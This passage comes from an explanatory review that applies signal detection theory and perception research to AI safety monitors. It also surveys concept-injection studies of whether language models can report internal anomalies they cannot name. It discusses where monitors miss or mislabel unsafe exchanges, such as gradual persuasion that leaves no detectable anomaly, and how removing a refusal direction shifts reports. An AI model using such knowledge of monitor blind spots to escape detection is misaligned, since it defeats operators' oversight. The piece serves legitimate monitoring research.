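|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 73.0 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| Upside-down portraits | 67.6 | 20.4 | 10.9 |
| Red and green disks | 88.7 | 24.5 | 3.2 |
| Rectangles, half red and half green | 56.5 | 11.2 | 7.6 |

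With upright portraits, the excess over guessing was small, at 4.3 trials in 100, but statistically significant. It was much larger for the disks, where three disks of the same colour switched to the other colour, making the whole display redder or greener. Observers could notice that shift without knowing which disks had caused it, and they failed if they couldn't click on any of the three. When two rectangles swapped their red and green halves instead, the overall amount of each colour stayed the same, and the excess was not statistically significant.

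Howe and Webb concluded that people can notice a change in a scene's overall statistics without knowing which object changed. The contrast between disks and rectangles is good evidence for this, although the two displays also differed in the number and shape of the items. Their conclusion fits the results of Meese and Summers, since a measure that combines information from the whole display is good for detection but bad for finding the source.

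This answers the objection that observers were only checking a hunch or guessing blindly, but it doesn't fully rule out a single process that both detects and identifies changes. Weak evidence for several possible changes could add up to a "yes" and produce the same excess without any special sense for change. Howe and Webb describe their observers as having partial information, and note that people in the disk experiment often knew something about the change, such as that the display had become redder.

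### A half-second look at a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say that an image looks bad before they have found anything wrong in it. In *The Gist of the Abnormal* (2013), Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues tested whether such impressions are accurate. Radiologists who saw each mammogram for a quarter of a second could distinguish normal from abnormal with a d′ of about 0.7, while untrained people could not. After a half-second view, radiologists could still detect abnormality but did no better than chance at marking its location on an outline of the breasts.

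The finding challenged Kundel and Nodine's older theory that the first glance directs a radiologist's eyes to suspicious places. Evans and colleagues proposed that the first glance can instead work as a general alert that makes the radiologist search the whole image more thoroughly.

A follow-up, *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016), showed radiologists one breast at a time. They detected cancer with a d′ of 1.16, but again did not mark its location significantly better than chance. They also did better than chance (d′ of 0.59) when they saw only the opposite breast, which had no visible cancer. Patches of tissue without a lesion, each covering about an eighth of a breast, gave a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40. If the eight parts provided independent evidence, the whole breast would give a d′ of about 0.9 to 1.2, so a weak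 signal spread through the tissue could in principle account for the results with whole breasts.

*Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) disputed the claim about location. A result that isn't significantly above chance doesn't prove that radiologists know nothing about the location. A click just outside a lesion also counts as a miss, even though the radiologist may have had roughly the right place in mind.

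Twelve experienced readers examined 160 mammograms, half of which contained a single mass. The table shows how often readers clicked on the mass after correctly reporting that there was one. A random click would have hit the mass 4.4% of the time.

| Breast tissue | Viewing time | Clicked on the mass |
|---|---|---|
| Low density, mass easier to see | 250 ms | 34.6% |
| Low density, mass easier to see | 1,000 ms | 55.0% |
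| High density, mass harder to see | 250 ms | 10.8% |
| High density, mass harder to see | 1,000 ms | 23.8% |

All four results are significantly above chance. When Carrigan and colleagues also accepted clicks close to the mass, the lowest result rose from 10.8% to 20.4%, compared with a chance rate of 9.1%.

Even so, readers got the location wrong most of the time in the hardest condition, where their d′ for detection was only 0.44. An unbiased reader with that d′ would report a mass in about 59% of the images that had one and 41% of those that didn't, so many of the correct reports must have been lucky guesses, which provide no location. Carrigan and colleagues applied Howe and Webb's correction for guessing and found no sign that readers of dense images detected masses without locating them more often than luck would predict, but they had too few such trials for a proper statistical test.

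The two groups also used different images. Evans's first study included tissue distortions with no clear boundary, whereas Carrigan and colleagues chose only images with a distinct mass. Carrigan's readers were also more experienced. A later study from the same group, *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, supports the view that radiologists quickly register where an abnormality is. Lung nodules drew radiologists' attention to the right place in chest images shown for only 200 ms, even though the nodules were irrelevant to the task.

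The results from the opposite breast are harder to dismiss, because that breast had no lesion to locate. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, also tested mammograms taken before any sign of cancer was visible. Twenty-three readers rated each image after seeing it for half a second. The median area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.81 for current cancers and 0.555 for the earlier images.

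That signal is real but too weak to use by itself. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) found it again and reported that unlimited viewing time made it no stronger. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* tested 39 radiologists and found that they disagreed about which images look bad, with agreement of 0.31 on a scale where 0.75 counts as good. Cancers were also far more common in these experiments than in real screening, where the rate is roughly 0.3%, and people tend to miss rare targets more often.

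Some evidence comes from real screening. Brennan and colleagues cite research on women whose radiologists called them back because something felt wrong, although the radiologists couldn't locate a cancer. Over the next three to ten years, these women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely to develop large, aggressive cancers as women who weren't called back.

### Detection doesn't always come first

Locating something is different from naming it. Hughes's observers could point to nearly every change they noticed but could fully identify few of them. In the disk experiment, people could often tell that the display had become redder without being able to point to a disk that had changed. The radiologists knew before each image appeared that they were looking for signs of cancer, so their dispute is about location, not category.

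For a monitor, the location of a problem might be one message or tool call in a long conversation, and its type might be a data leak. The mammogram studies are therefore better evidence that a monitor could flag a conversation without finding the harmful part than that it could flag one without knowing the type of harm. The experiments with gratings and chessboards give more direct evidence about detecting something without knowing its type.

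Some evidence even suggests that people can locate a change they haven't reported. Howe and Webb describe an experiment by Fernandez-Duque and Thornton in which observers who said they had noticed no change still did better than chance at choosing which of two rectangles had changed. Mitroff, Simons and Franconeri replied that the observers might instead have remembered that some items had stayed the same. A strict cut-off for saying "yes" could also explain the result, because someone can have too little evidence to report a change but enough to favour one rectangle.

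Experiments on motion show that whether people can detect a moving pattern without knowing its direction depends on the signal. Nakayama and Silverman found that when a grating shifted by a small amount, people needed about twice as much contrast to say which way it had moved as to see that it had moved. But when gratings moved rapidly in opposite directions, Watson and colleagues found that people identified the direction as often as they detected the grating. People had to name a direction in both experiments, so that requirement doesn't by itself explain the gap in the first.

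People don't always detect a thing before they can identify it. The gap between detection and identification accuracy depends on how much the evidence for the alternatives overlaps and on whether the observer keeps track of which detector responded. It also depends on how the experimenter scores the two answers, since a theorem links the two accuracies under some conditions and part of a gap can come from the arithmetic of scoring. A monitor's designers therefore can't assume that a presence detector will pick up weaker signs of trouble than a set of well-labelled detectors would. They have more reason to expect this when their categories resemble one another, or when the signs of trouble are slight and spread throughout a conversation.

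## How much of the gap is just arithmetic?

A monitor with only one mechanism can still detect more unsafe exchanges than it names correctly, because flagging an unsafe exchange counts as a detection whatever triggered the flag. Suppose the company assistant leaks a customer file and the leak detector in the monitor's classifier bank misses it, but the weapons detector fires on something harmless in the same exchange. The monitor gets credit for detecting the problem even though it names the wrong type.

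Radiology researchers worked out how often this should happen. *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine* (Metz, Starr and Lusted, 1976) describes a reader who misses a lesion but mistakes a patch of normal background for one. The reader reports a lesion, which is scored as a correct detection. If the reader also has to locate the lesion, the same response is scored as wrong. *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images* (Starr, Metz and colleagues, 1975) derives a theorem that uses a reader's ordinary ROC curve to predict how many points the reader will lose this way, and confirms it in an experiment. Psychologists then applied the theorem to naming a signal as well as locating it.

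### The theorem

A hypothetical monitor has a bank of M channels, one for each category of trouble. Each channel responds to its own category and otherwise produces only random noise. The monitor raises a flag if the largest response is above the cut-off, and names the category of the channel that produced it.

For any level x, let A be the chance that a channel with nothing to detect stays below x, and let B be the same chance for the channel whose category is present. B is smaller than A because the signal raises that channel's response.

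If the cut-off were at x, a safe exchange would escape a flag only if all M channels stayed below it. An unsafe exchange would escape only if the right channel and the M − 1 others all did. With f for the false-alarm rate and h for the hit rate at that cut-off:

1 − f = A^M

1 − h = B × A^(M−1)

Dividing the second line by the first gives (1 − h)/(1 − f) = B/A.

Let a be the chance that the response of a channel with nothing to detect lands in a very narrow band at x. On an unsafe exchange, the monitor picks a wrong name at this level if one of the M − 1 wrong channels lands in the band and every other channel, including the right one, stays below it. This happens with probability (M − 1) × a × B × A^(M−2). On a safe exchange, the largest response lands in the band with probability M × a × A^(M−1), which is the amount df that the band adds to the false-alarm rate. The chance of a wrong name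 at this level on an unsafe exchange is therefore df × (M − 1)/M × B/A.

Adding up all the bands above the cut-off gives the total share of unsafe exchanges that the monitor flags under the wrong name. Subtracting this from the hit rate gives the theorem:

P(flagged and correctly named) = H − ((M − 1)/M) × ∫ (1 − h)/(1 − f) df, from f = 0 to f = F

H and F are the hit rate and false-alarm rate at the cut-off in use, and h and f take the values of those rates at every stricter cut-off. Everything on the right-hand side except M comes from the ROC curve, so a tester can make the prediction without knowing the channels' responses or assuming that they follow bell curves. The joint detection-and-identification ROC curve plots correctly named hits against false alarms. It lies below the ordinary ROC curve because some hits are really false alarms that happened on unsafe exchanges.

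The theorem assumes that the categories are equally easy to detect and orthogonal, meaning that each sets off only its own channel. It also assumes that the noise in the channels is independent and that only one kind of trouble can be present at a time.

Metz, Starr and Lusted (1975), in *Observer Performance in Detecting Multiple Radiographic Signals*, extended the same reasoning to images that might contain zero, one or two small plastic beads. Six observers counted the beads, and their results followed curves predicted from how well they detected a single bead. Metz and his co-authors judged the agreement by eye because they knew of no suitable statistical test.

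Separate cut-offs cause more difficulty. A single ROC curve no longer determines how often the labels are right if an operator can move the cut-off for weapons without moving the one for leaks, as PGuard allows. Even two types of lesion give nine possible combinations of truth and answer. Metz and colleagues noted in 1976 that one theory needed two measured rates to predict the rest and another needed five.

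### Ten categories and a d′ of 2

Suppose a monitor has ten channels, and each separates its own category from noise with a d′ of 2. To flag only 1% of safe exchanges, the operator has to set the cut-off 3.09 standard deviations above the average noise response. If flagging 20% is acceptable, the cut-off can drop to 2.01. The table gives the results for unsafe exchanges.

| False-alarm rate | Flagged | Flagged and correctly named | Share of these flags with the right name |
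|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 14% | 94% |
| 5% | 32% | 28% | 89% |
| 10% | 43% | 37% | 85% |
| 20% | 59% | 47% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |

At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the monitor detects 59% of the unsafe exchanges but correctly names the type of only 47%. The model has only ten scores and a rule for picking the largest, so the gap can't come from a general danger detector that works when the category detectors fail.

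Lowering the cut-off also makes the labels less accurate. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 20% flags another 44% of the unsafe exchanges. About 75% of these new flags have the right label, compared with 94% of the original ones, and the figure is about 62% for exchanges that only just clear the lower cut-off. An operator who loosens a cut-off should therefore trust the new labels less than the old ones. Overall label accuracy would not show this drop, because it averages the strong flags with the weak ones.

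These percentages exclude false alarms on safe exchanges, which also come with a category name that is always wrong. The number of these false alarms an operator sees depends on the base rate of unsafe exchanges.

### Faint tones

*Detection and recognition* (Parasuraman, Richer and Beatty, 1982) tested the theorem on people listening for faint tones in noise. Half the trials contained a tone, which lasted a twentieth of a second. Six listeners had to tell apart two possible tones, and four other listeners had to tell apart four. After each trial, listeners answered "yes" or "no" to whether there had been a tone, said whether they were sure, and then named a tone, even if they were sure there hadn't been one. Each listener did at least 1,200 trials.

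The table shows how often listeners named the tone correctly, as a share of all trials with a tone. It combines the "sure" and "unsure" answers.

| Answer | Two tones: observed | Two tones: predicted | Four tones: observed | Four tones: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "yes" and named the tone | 51% | 54% | 48% | 53% |
| Said "no" and named the tone | 22% | 30% | 15% | 21% |

When listeners said "yes", the prediction was only three to five points too high, so most of the difference between hearing a tone and naming it needs no special explanation. The prediction was further off when listeners said "no". They may have put less effort into naming a tone they didn't think they had heard, or the tones may have been harder to tell apart than the theorem assumes. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

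As the model predicts, listeners named the tone more accurately when they were sure they had heard one. With four possible tones, they were right 81% of the time when sure, and 56% when they said "yes" but were unsure. Guessing would have given 25%.

The theorem also worked in visual experiments summarized in *Temporal Factors in Sonar Target Classification* (Swets, 1979). Observers watched a display fill up with simple lines and, after each stage, said whether a signal was there and which one it was. The ordinary ROC curve predicted the joint curve well.

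### What survives a miss

When listeners said "no, but I'm not sure", nine of the ten still did better than chance at naming the tone they had just denied hearing. The averages were 62% for two tones (where guessing gives 50%) and 52% for four. When they were sure there had been no tone, the result was no longer reliable, with six above chance and four at or below it.

This follows from the way a cut-off works, though it can look like unconscious perception. *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* explains that, in signal detection theory, a miss happens when the evidence falls short of the observer's cut-off, and that evidence can still favour one possibility over the others. Some older theories held instead that a signal either crosses a fixed sensory threshold or leaves no trace, in which case a listener who had missed a tone could only guess its name.

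When the ten-channel monitor misses an unsafe exchange, its responses can still indicate the type of trouble. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, it misses 41% of the unsafe exchanges, and the right channel has the largest response in about half of those misses, against one in ten by chance. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it misses 85%, and the right channel has the largest response in about 63% of them. This share is higher at the stricter cut-off because the misses then include many fairly strong signals as well as the weak ones.

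That doesn't help the operator find the misses. Some channel scores highest on every safe exchange too, so a name is informative only once something else has shown that the exchange was unsafe. If a customer complains that their file turned up elsewhere, for instance, an engineer could look up that day's scores and see which channel was highest. A classifier bank produces those scores for every exchange, so the operator only has to save them. A monitor that runs its category classifier only after a presence detector fires has no category scores for the exchanges it missed, though an engineer could run the classifier later on a saved transcript.

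### When categories overlap

Real categories of trouble aren't orthogonal. In an extreme case, two of them, such as YuFeng-XGuard's malicious code and hacker attack, might produce the same evidence. The monitor could then detect both perfectly but would have to guess which one it had found.

In the ten-channel example, a stricter cut-off makes names more accurate because fewer flags come from noise in the wrong channel. It doesn't help when two categories overlap so completely that they produce identical evidence, because the name is then right half the time however strong the signal is. A tester can therefore get a first idea of what is causing wrong names by looking at only the highest-scoring flags. Errors that remain there point to overlap, and the rest probably came from noise. Morgan's results with scrambled chessboards looked like overlap, since he kept confusing contrast with blur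 even when the change was large.

In *Identification and Scaling of Complex Visual Patterns*, Swets, Green and Getty (1977) measured how overlap affects the theorem's predictions. They turned recordings of eight underwater sounds, including a torpedo, a diesel engine and a rain squall, into striped patterns on a screen. Four patterns counted as signals and four as noise, and three observers had to say whether each pattern was a signal and which of the four signals it was. This resembles a sonar operator's job, where the difficulty is often telling a submarine from a school of fish when both may be clearly audible.

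The experiment was repeated with different sets of four signals. The last column shows how far each observer's rate of correctly named detections was from the theorem's prediction.

| What the four signals shared | Detection (area under ROC curve) | Correctly named | Difference from prediction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single feature | 0.83 | 89% | +3.8, +8.7, +4.3 |
| Fast pulses | 0.96 | 78% | −12.2, −36.2, −3.8 |
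| Little low-frequency energy | 0.93 | 86% | −7.3, −7.6, −6.9 |

When all four signals pulsed fast and all the noise patterns pulsed slowly, the pulse rate showed that a signal was present but was much less useful for telling which one, so observers detected more signals and named fewer. When the signals had no feature in common, observers did better at naming than the theorem predicted. Swets and his co-authors explain that an observer could tell which signal a pattern must be, if it was a signal, before ruling out a similar noise pattern.

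The sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were only three observers, one of them an experimenter, but the direction was the same for all three every time.

A safety monitor could face either situation. A request about a toxin is easy to recognize as biology but harder to judge as harmful, so a monitor might name this kind of trouble more accurately than its detection curve would predict. Naming should be less accurate than predicted when categories share an obvious sign of trouble and differ only in the details. Text meant to override the assistant's instructions, for example, may look suspicious well before it is clear whether the aim is to steal data or misuse a permission. These inferences extend findings about striped patterns to language, so an operator would need to check them on the monitor's own categories.

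### What would show that there are two mechanisms?

Naming fewer signals than the theorem predicts doesn't prove that a system has a separate detector for trouble in general, because overlap or a different way of combining the scores would produce the same shortfall.

Suppose that trouble of any kind raises each of a monitor's ten scores by 0.63 standard deviations. Adding the scores gives a total with a d′ of 2, because the signal grows tenfold while independent noise grows only by the square root of ten. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the total would catch 88% of unsafe exchanges, but the largest score would name the right category only one time in ten. The only change to the monitor is that its scores are summed. A similar effect may explain why people could detect the disks and checkerboard patterns but not pin them down.

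A better test would measure the overlap separately and then check whether any shortfall remains. Swets describes a way to do this with people, which uses their ratings of how similar the signals look to predict which ones they will confuse. Across three experiments, the method explained an average of more than 90% of the variation in 33 tables of individual observers' confusions. If a system still detected many more signals than it could name after the tester allowed for such confusions, it would be more plausible that detection uses a separate source of evidence.

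Another approach is to look for something that changes detection without changing naming, or the reverse, but the signals have to stay the same. In the sonar experiment, the detection score was 0.13 higher for the set with fast pulses than for the set with no shared feature, while naming was 11 points lower. Swets and colleagues could predict the order of both sets of scores from how similar the patterns were to one another, so these opposite changes are weaker evidence for two mechanisms than they look. Changing the rewards isn't enough either, because that mostly moves the observer's cut-off, as Ashby and Wenger (2023) note in *Statistical decision theory*.

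Parasuraman and colleagues studied the mechanisms more directly by recording electrical activity from the scalp while people listened for the tones. An early response, about a tenth of a second after the tone, was larger when listeners were more confident that they had heard something, but didn't depend on whether they named the tone correctly. A later response varied with both. A slow voltage shift that overlapped with the later response was larger when listeners named the tone correctly, but didn't vary with their confidence. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that detection and recognition are partly independent processes that run at the same time and draw on the same accumulating evidence.

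Their recordings are the best evidence here for some separation, but a single bank of channels could produce part of this pattern. In such a bank, the size of the largest response determines whether the listener says "yes", and its lead over the second largest determines how likely the name is to be right. A brain signal that followed this lead would be larger for correctly named tones even if it had no evidence of its own. The slow shift is harder to explain this way. The lead usually grows with the largest response, so a shift that followed the lead should also have varied with confidence. The researchers hadn't expected that result, and it comes from only ten listeners.

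## Can language models notice anomalies in themselves that they cannot name?

Experiments haven't settled whether people can have a general sense that something is wrong without being able to name it. Language models are easier to study, because researchers can put a known signal inside a model, ask the model about it and trace what happened in between. If a model can tell that its own processing is abnormal, an operator could ask it whether something is wrong and use the reply as a presence detector.

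Several models report disturbances more often than they can name them. Models vary a lot in how much of this is detection and how much is a tendency to say "yes".

### How concept injection works

The standard experiment comes from Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which tested Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey calls the technique concept injection. It has four steps:

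1. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and records its activations just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for many other words leaves a vector that stands for bread.
2. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. While the model reads the question and writes its reply, the researcher adds the vector to its activations at one layer. If h is the original activations, v the vector and α the chosen strength, the new activations are h + αv.
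4. A second language model grades the reply. To pass, the reply has to claim an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and it has to name the right concept.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the Claude models in public use reported one.

Adding the bread vector makes a model more likely to say "bread" whatever the question is, an effect called steering, which makes naming the concept less impressive. Steering explains less well why the model would say that it detects an injection, since bread has nothing to do with injections. People looking at faint gratings get no such help with naming, so it is more surprising when a model detects an injection and then names the wrong thing.

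Lindsey also injected random vectors, which don't stand for any known concept. Opus 4.1 reported these in 9 of 100 trials, and only at a higher strength. Both in this test and when Lindsey reversed the concept vectors, the words it offered followed no clear pattern and included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspected that the model had made up these labels, even if it had detected something.

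### Apples everywhere

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported up to 53.9% of injections and Llama up to 31.7%, depending on the layer. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. These percentages exclude incoherent replies, which strong injections often cause.

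Neither model raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama had 50. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would raise none in 30 trials about a fifth of the time.

"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The others tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a mechanism with access to the injected concept would produce wrong guesses related to it. They conclude that the models must detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is.

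Their grading weakens this argument. The grader had instructions to accept anything in the same area of meaning, such as "weather" for lightning, and to mark a guess wrong only if it was clearly unrelated. Near misses therefore counted as correct, and the guesses marked wrong were bound to look unrelated. But the naming rates stayed below 14% even with this lenient grading, so the models rarely came close to the right concept.

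The theorem about wrong names doesn't explain much of the gap either. It assumes that a wrong name comes from noise that would also cause false alarms, so the gap between detection and naming can't exceed the false-alarm rate. At layer 30, Llama had a gap of about 19 points but raised no false alarms in 50 trials.

However, control trials measure false alarms in an undisturbed model. If an injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, the controls understate how often it says "yes" without detecting the injection.

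### Would it say yes to anything?

Lederman and Mahowald tested for this by injecting concepts while asking questions whose answer should be "no". On most plain factual questions, the injections had almost no effect. One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which Qwen answered "yes" 22.7% of the time.

Qwen made false claims more often when the questions resembled the original experiment. At layer 30 and the highest strength, it said that it could feel hands 29% of the time and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It reported real injections more often than it made either of these false claims, so some of its reports probably reflect detection. But at many other layers, it was about as likely to report an injection in a different model, about which it had no evidence, as in itself.

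At some layers, Qwen reported its own injections much more often than another model's. An earlier version of the study took this as evidence that Qwen has direct access to its internal state. Lederman and Mahowald have since lost confidence in that reading, because the question about the other model used a longer prompt, and Qwen also reported its own injections less often when asked about itself in an equally long prompt.

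The problem can be worse in small models. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that a general shift toward answering "yes" entirely explained Llama 3.1 8B's apparent detections. Yet the same model could identify which of ten sentences contained an injection with up to 88% accuracy, against 10% by chance. A bias toward "yes" can't help with that task, because the model has to pick one of the ten sentences.

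Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoided both steering and the bias toward "yes". They disturbed the activations for one of two sentences by setting some of them to zero at random (dropout) or adding random numbers (Gaussian noise). Neither disturbance represents a word, so it can't push the right answer into the model's reply. All eight models picked the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time when the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%.

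Telling the two kinds of disturbance apart was much harder. Only two of the eight models showed any ability to do it without examples. Most of the others learned to do it from labelled examples in the prompt, so their activations must have contained some information about the type. This resembles the selective but unlabelled detectors that Watson and Robson described in human vision.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used the prompt to tell models that they were obsessed with some concept, without altering their activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. When given the option to report a manipulated prompt instead, neither model could reliably distinguish one from an injection. A "yes" from these models may therefore mean only that something about the situation is odd, and odd prompts are often harmless.

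### Separate mechanisms

If detection and naming use different mechanisms, it should be possible to change one without changing the other much. Lederman and Mahowald tried this in two ways and also looked at the timing of each:

- **Giving away the answer.** They made the model say the concept ("Bread.") instead of "Ok." before the question. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. But a hint could improve guesses even if there were only one mechanism, so this is weak evidence.
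- **Stopping the injection before the reply.** Qwen's detection rate barely changed, while it mentioned the concept much less often. However, this drop came at layers 50 to 90. At layers 20 to 40, which include those where Qwen's reports are most credible, there was no significant drop.
- **Timing.** Qwen often committed to "yes" with its first word. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took about 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. This fits the idea that Qwen blurts out "apple" unless steering has time to push it toward the right word.

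Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence inside a model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, they injected 500 concepts into Google's Gemma 3 27B. To measure naming separately from detection, they started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let it finish. They call this forced identification, because the model has to name something whether or not it would have reported an injection.

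Detection was best when researchers injected concepts in the middle layers, while forced identification kept improving toward the later ones. They traced detection to two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that can be isolated and switched on or off. "Gate" features push the model to answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carrier" features respond to injections and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes".

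When Macar and colleagues held the main gates at their normal, no-injection levels, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, while forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The injected concepts were the same throughout, so this difference is better evidence that detection and identification use separate mechanisms than the wrong guesses or the effect of hints.

The circuit looks more like many detectors feeding into a shared yes-or-no decision than an alarm that ignores content altogether. Some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and detection rates ranged from 97% for trees to 0% for monuments. As with the monitor that adds up its ten category scores, combining the evidence can help detect an anomaly while losing the information needed to name it.

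Forced identification is useful for research but risky in a monitor, because it always produces a label. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), a study of models with a different architecture, reports that after a supplied "yes", the injected word was the most likely next word for 49 of 101 concepts in one model and 93 of 99 in another. These results are evidence of identification but not of detection, because they don't show that either model would have said "yes" by itself.

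### A better detector or a lower cut-off?

Training also affects whether a model reports detecting anything. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. At the same injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injections that the model both reported and named correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

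This large apparent improvement could come mostly from a change in the model's cut-off for saying "yes". The new rates give a d′ of about 1.8. The original model would have had the same d′ if its true false-alarm rate were about 0.12%, which would usually produce no false alarms in a few hundred control trials.

Other changes gave large gains without more false alarms. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that, when added to Gemma's activations, raised detection by about 75 points on concepts it hadn't been trained on. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report and name new concepts. According to Macar and colleagues, a later version of that work reached 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct naming, with no false alarms. Training can therefore make both abilities much better, but naming was still 24 points below detection.

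### Evidence that the content gets through

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a detector that ignores content. The researchers injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about it. Any effect therefore had to come from what the model had stored while reading the earlier text.

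With a plain prompt, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The signal was much stronger a few layers before the end of the model than in its final output. Lederman and Mahowald also found signs of detection in the middle layers on trials where their models answered "no".

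Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. They read the answer from a late layer and recovered up to 1.66 bits of information, out of a possible 3.17. The model almost always identified "programming" and usually "death" and "truth", but never "cats" or "bread". Across 24 versions of the prompt, those that improved detection also tended to improve naming (correlation 0.68). This suggests that the two abilities depend on something in common, although two larger models showed no significant correlation.

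Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering can leave traces after it stops. If the stored text is still biased toward death, the model may pick "death" from any list that includes it, without having recognized the injection. On this view, the experiment shows that information about the concept remains, but not that the model uses it to decide whether there was an injection.

One way to test the reply is to count how often a model says the concept when nobody asks about injections. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Did I See It or Think It?* with six models that process both images and text. They showed each model a blank grey image and injected a concept while the model answered. In one version they asked whether there was an injected thought and what it was, and in the other they asked only for the first word that came to mind.

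The table shows four of the models. The other two are less informative because they often reported injected thoughts when they saw ordinary pictures.

| Model | Reported an injection | Reported and named it | Named it when asked for any word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |

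Qwen3-VL-8B is the clearest case of detection without naming. It reported most concept injections, raised no false alarms in 151 trials without an injection, and reported only 9.3% of random vectors. But it named the injected concept less often than it did when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked it for any word at all.

Gemma is the clearest counterexample. Steering alone made it say the concept 3.3% of the time, so steering can't easily explain why it named the concept correctly in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts. Macar and colleagues found largely separate mechanisms for detecting and naming in this same model, so a model with separate mechanisms can still often do both correctly. Each model has to be tested to find out whether its reports contain information about the injected concept.

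### Asking the model as a form of monitoring

The operator of the company assistant could pause an exchange and ask the model whether anything unusual is happening in its processing. In the closest test, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. It said "yes" in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of those without, which gives a d′ of only about 0.64. A monitor this weak would flag a fifth of ordinary exchanges and catch about two-fifths of the disturbed ones.

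The low false-alarm rates come from experiments that told the model what to look for. Even then, the wording of the prompt matters a lot. With their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got their best accuracy, 84%, by putting meaningless filler text before a vague question. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when it was given the document that had helped Qwen. An operator would have to test the exact question on the exact model, and probably again after each update.

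Ordinary content can also make anomalies harder for a model to detect. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the grey image with a picture of an unrelated object, Gemma's detection rate fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. Real exchanges are full of content, so detection rates measured with a blank image are probably higher than they would be in real use.

Labels need even more caution than flags. When the models reported an injection, Gemma named it correctly about 70% of the time in the image experiment, Llama 3.1 405B 41% of the time at layer 30, and Qwen3-VL-8B 5% of the time. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also induced invented labels by adding a vector that pushed Gemma toward "yes". With their standard prompt, its false alarm rate reached 83%, and it reported thoughts about "apple" and "happiness".

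An operator can easily recognize "apple" as a bad label. But if the operator asked the model to choose between weapons, a data leak and a permissions breach, its default guess would look as plausible as a real finding. A model that defaults to "data leak" could send the privacy team problems unrelated to privacy. The operator could check for this by disturbing the model with random vectors and recording which category it names. If one category dominates, that label means little when it appears in real use.

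The biggest uncertainty is whether any of this applies to unsafe states. An injected vector comes from outside and usually clashes with the conversation. But if a user has gradually persuaded a model to help with a weapon, the model's activations may fit the conversation, so Macar's gates may have nothing to respond to.

The image study gives some reason to worry about this. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected a visual concept where Gemma processes the image, Gemma often treated it as part of the picture. It reported seeing the object in nearly half of trials, but reported an injection in at most 2%. With random disturbances in the same place, it reported an injection in up to 46% of trials.

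Making a model report more anomalies can also conflict with other safeguards. Removing Gemma's refusal direction made it report more injections, but an operator can't sensibly remove a model's refusals to make it easier to monitor. Rivera and Africa's training also weakened refusals, as Macar and colleagues note. They recommend treating self-reports as "an auxiliary signal rather than an authority" where safety is at stake. The company assistant's operator could let a "yes" trigger a closer check, ignore the label, and never let a "no" cancel another monitor's alarm.

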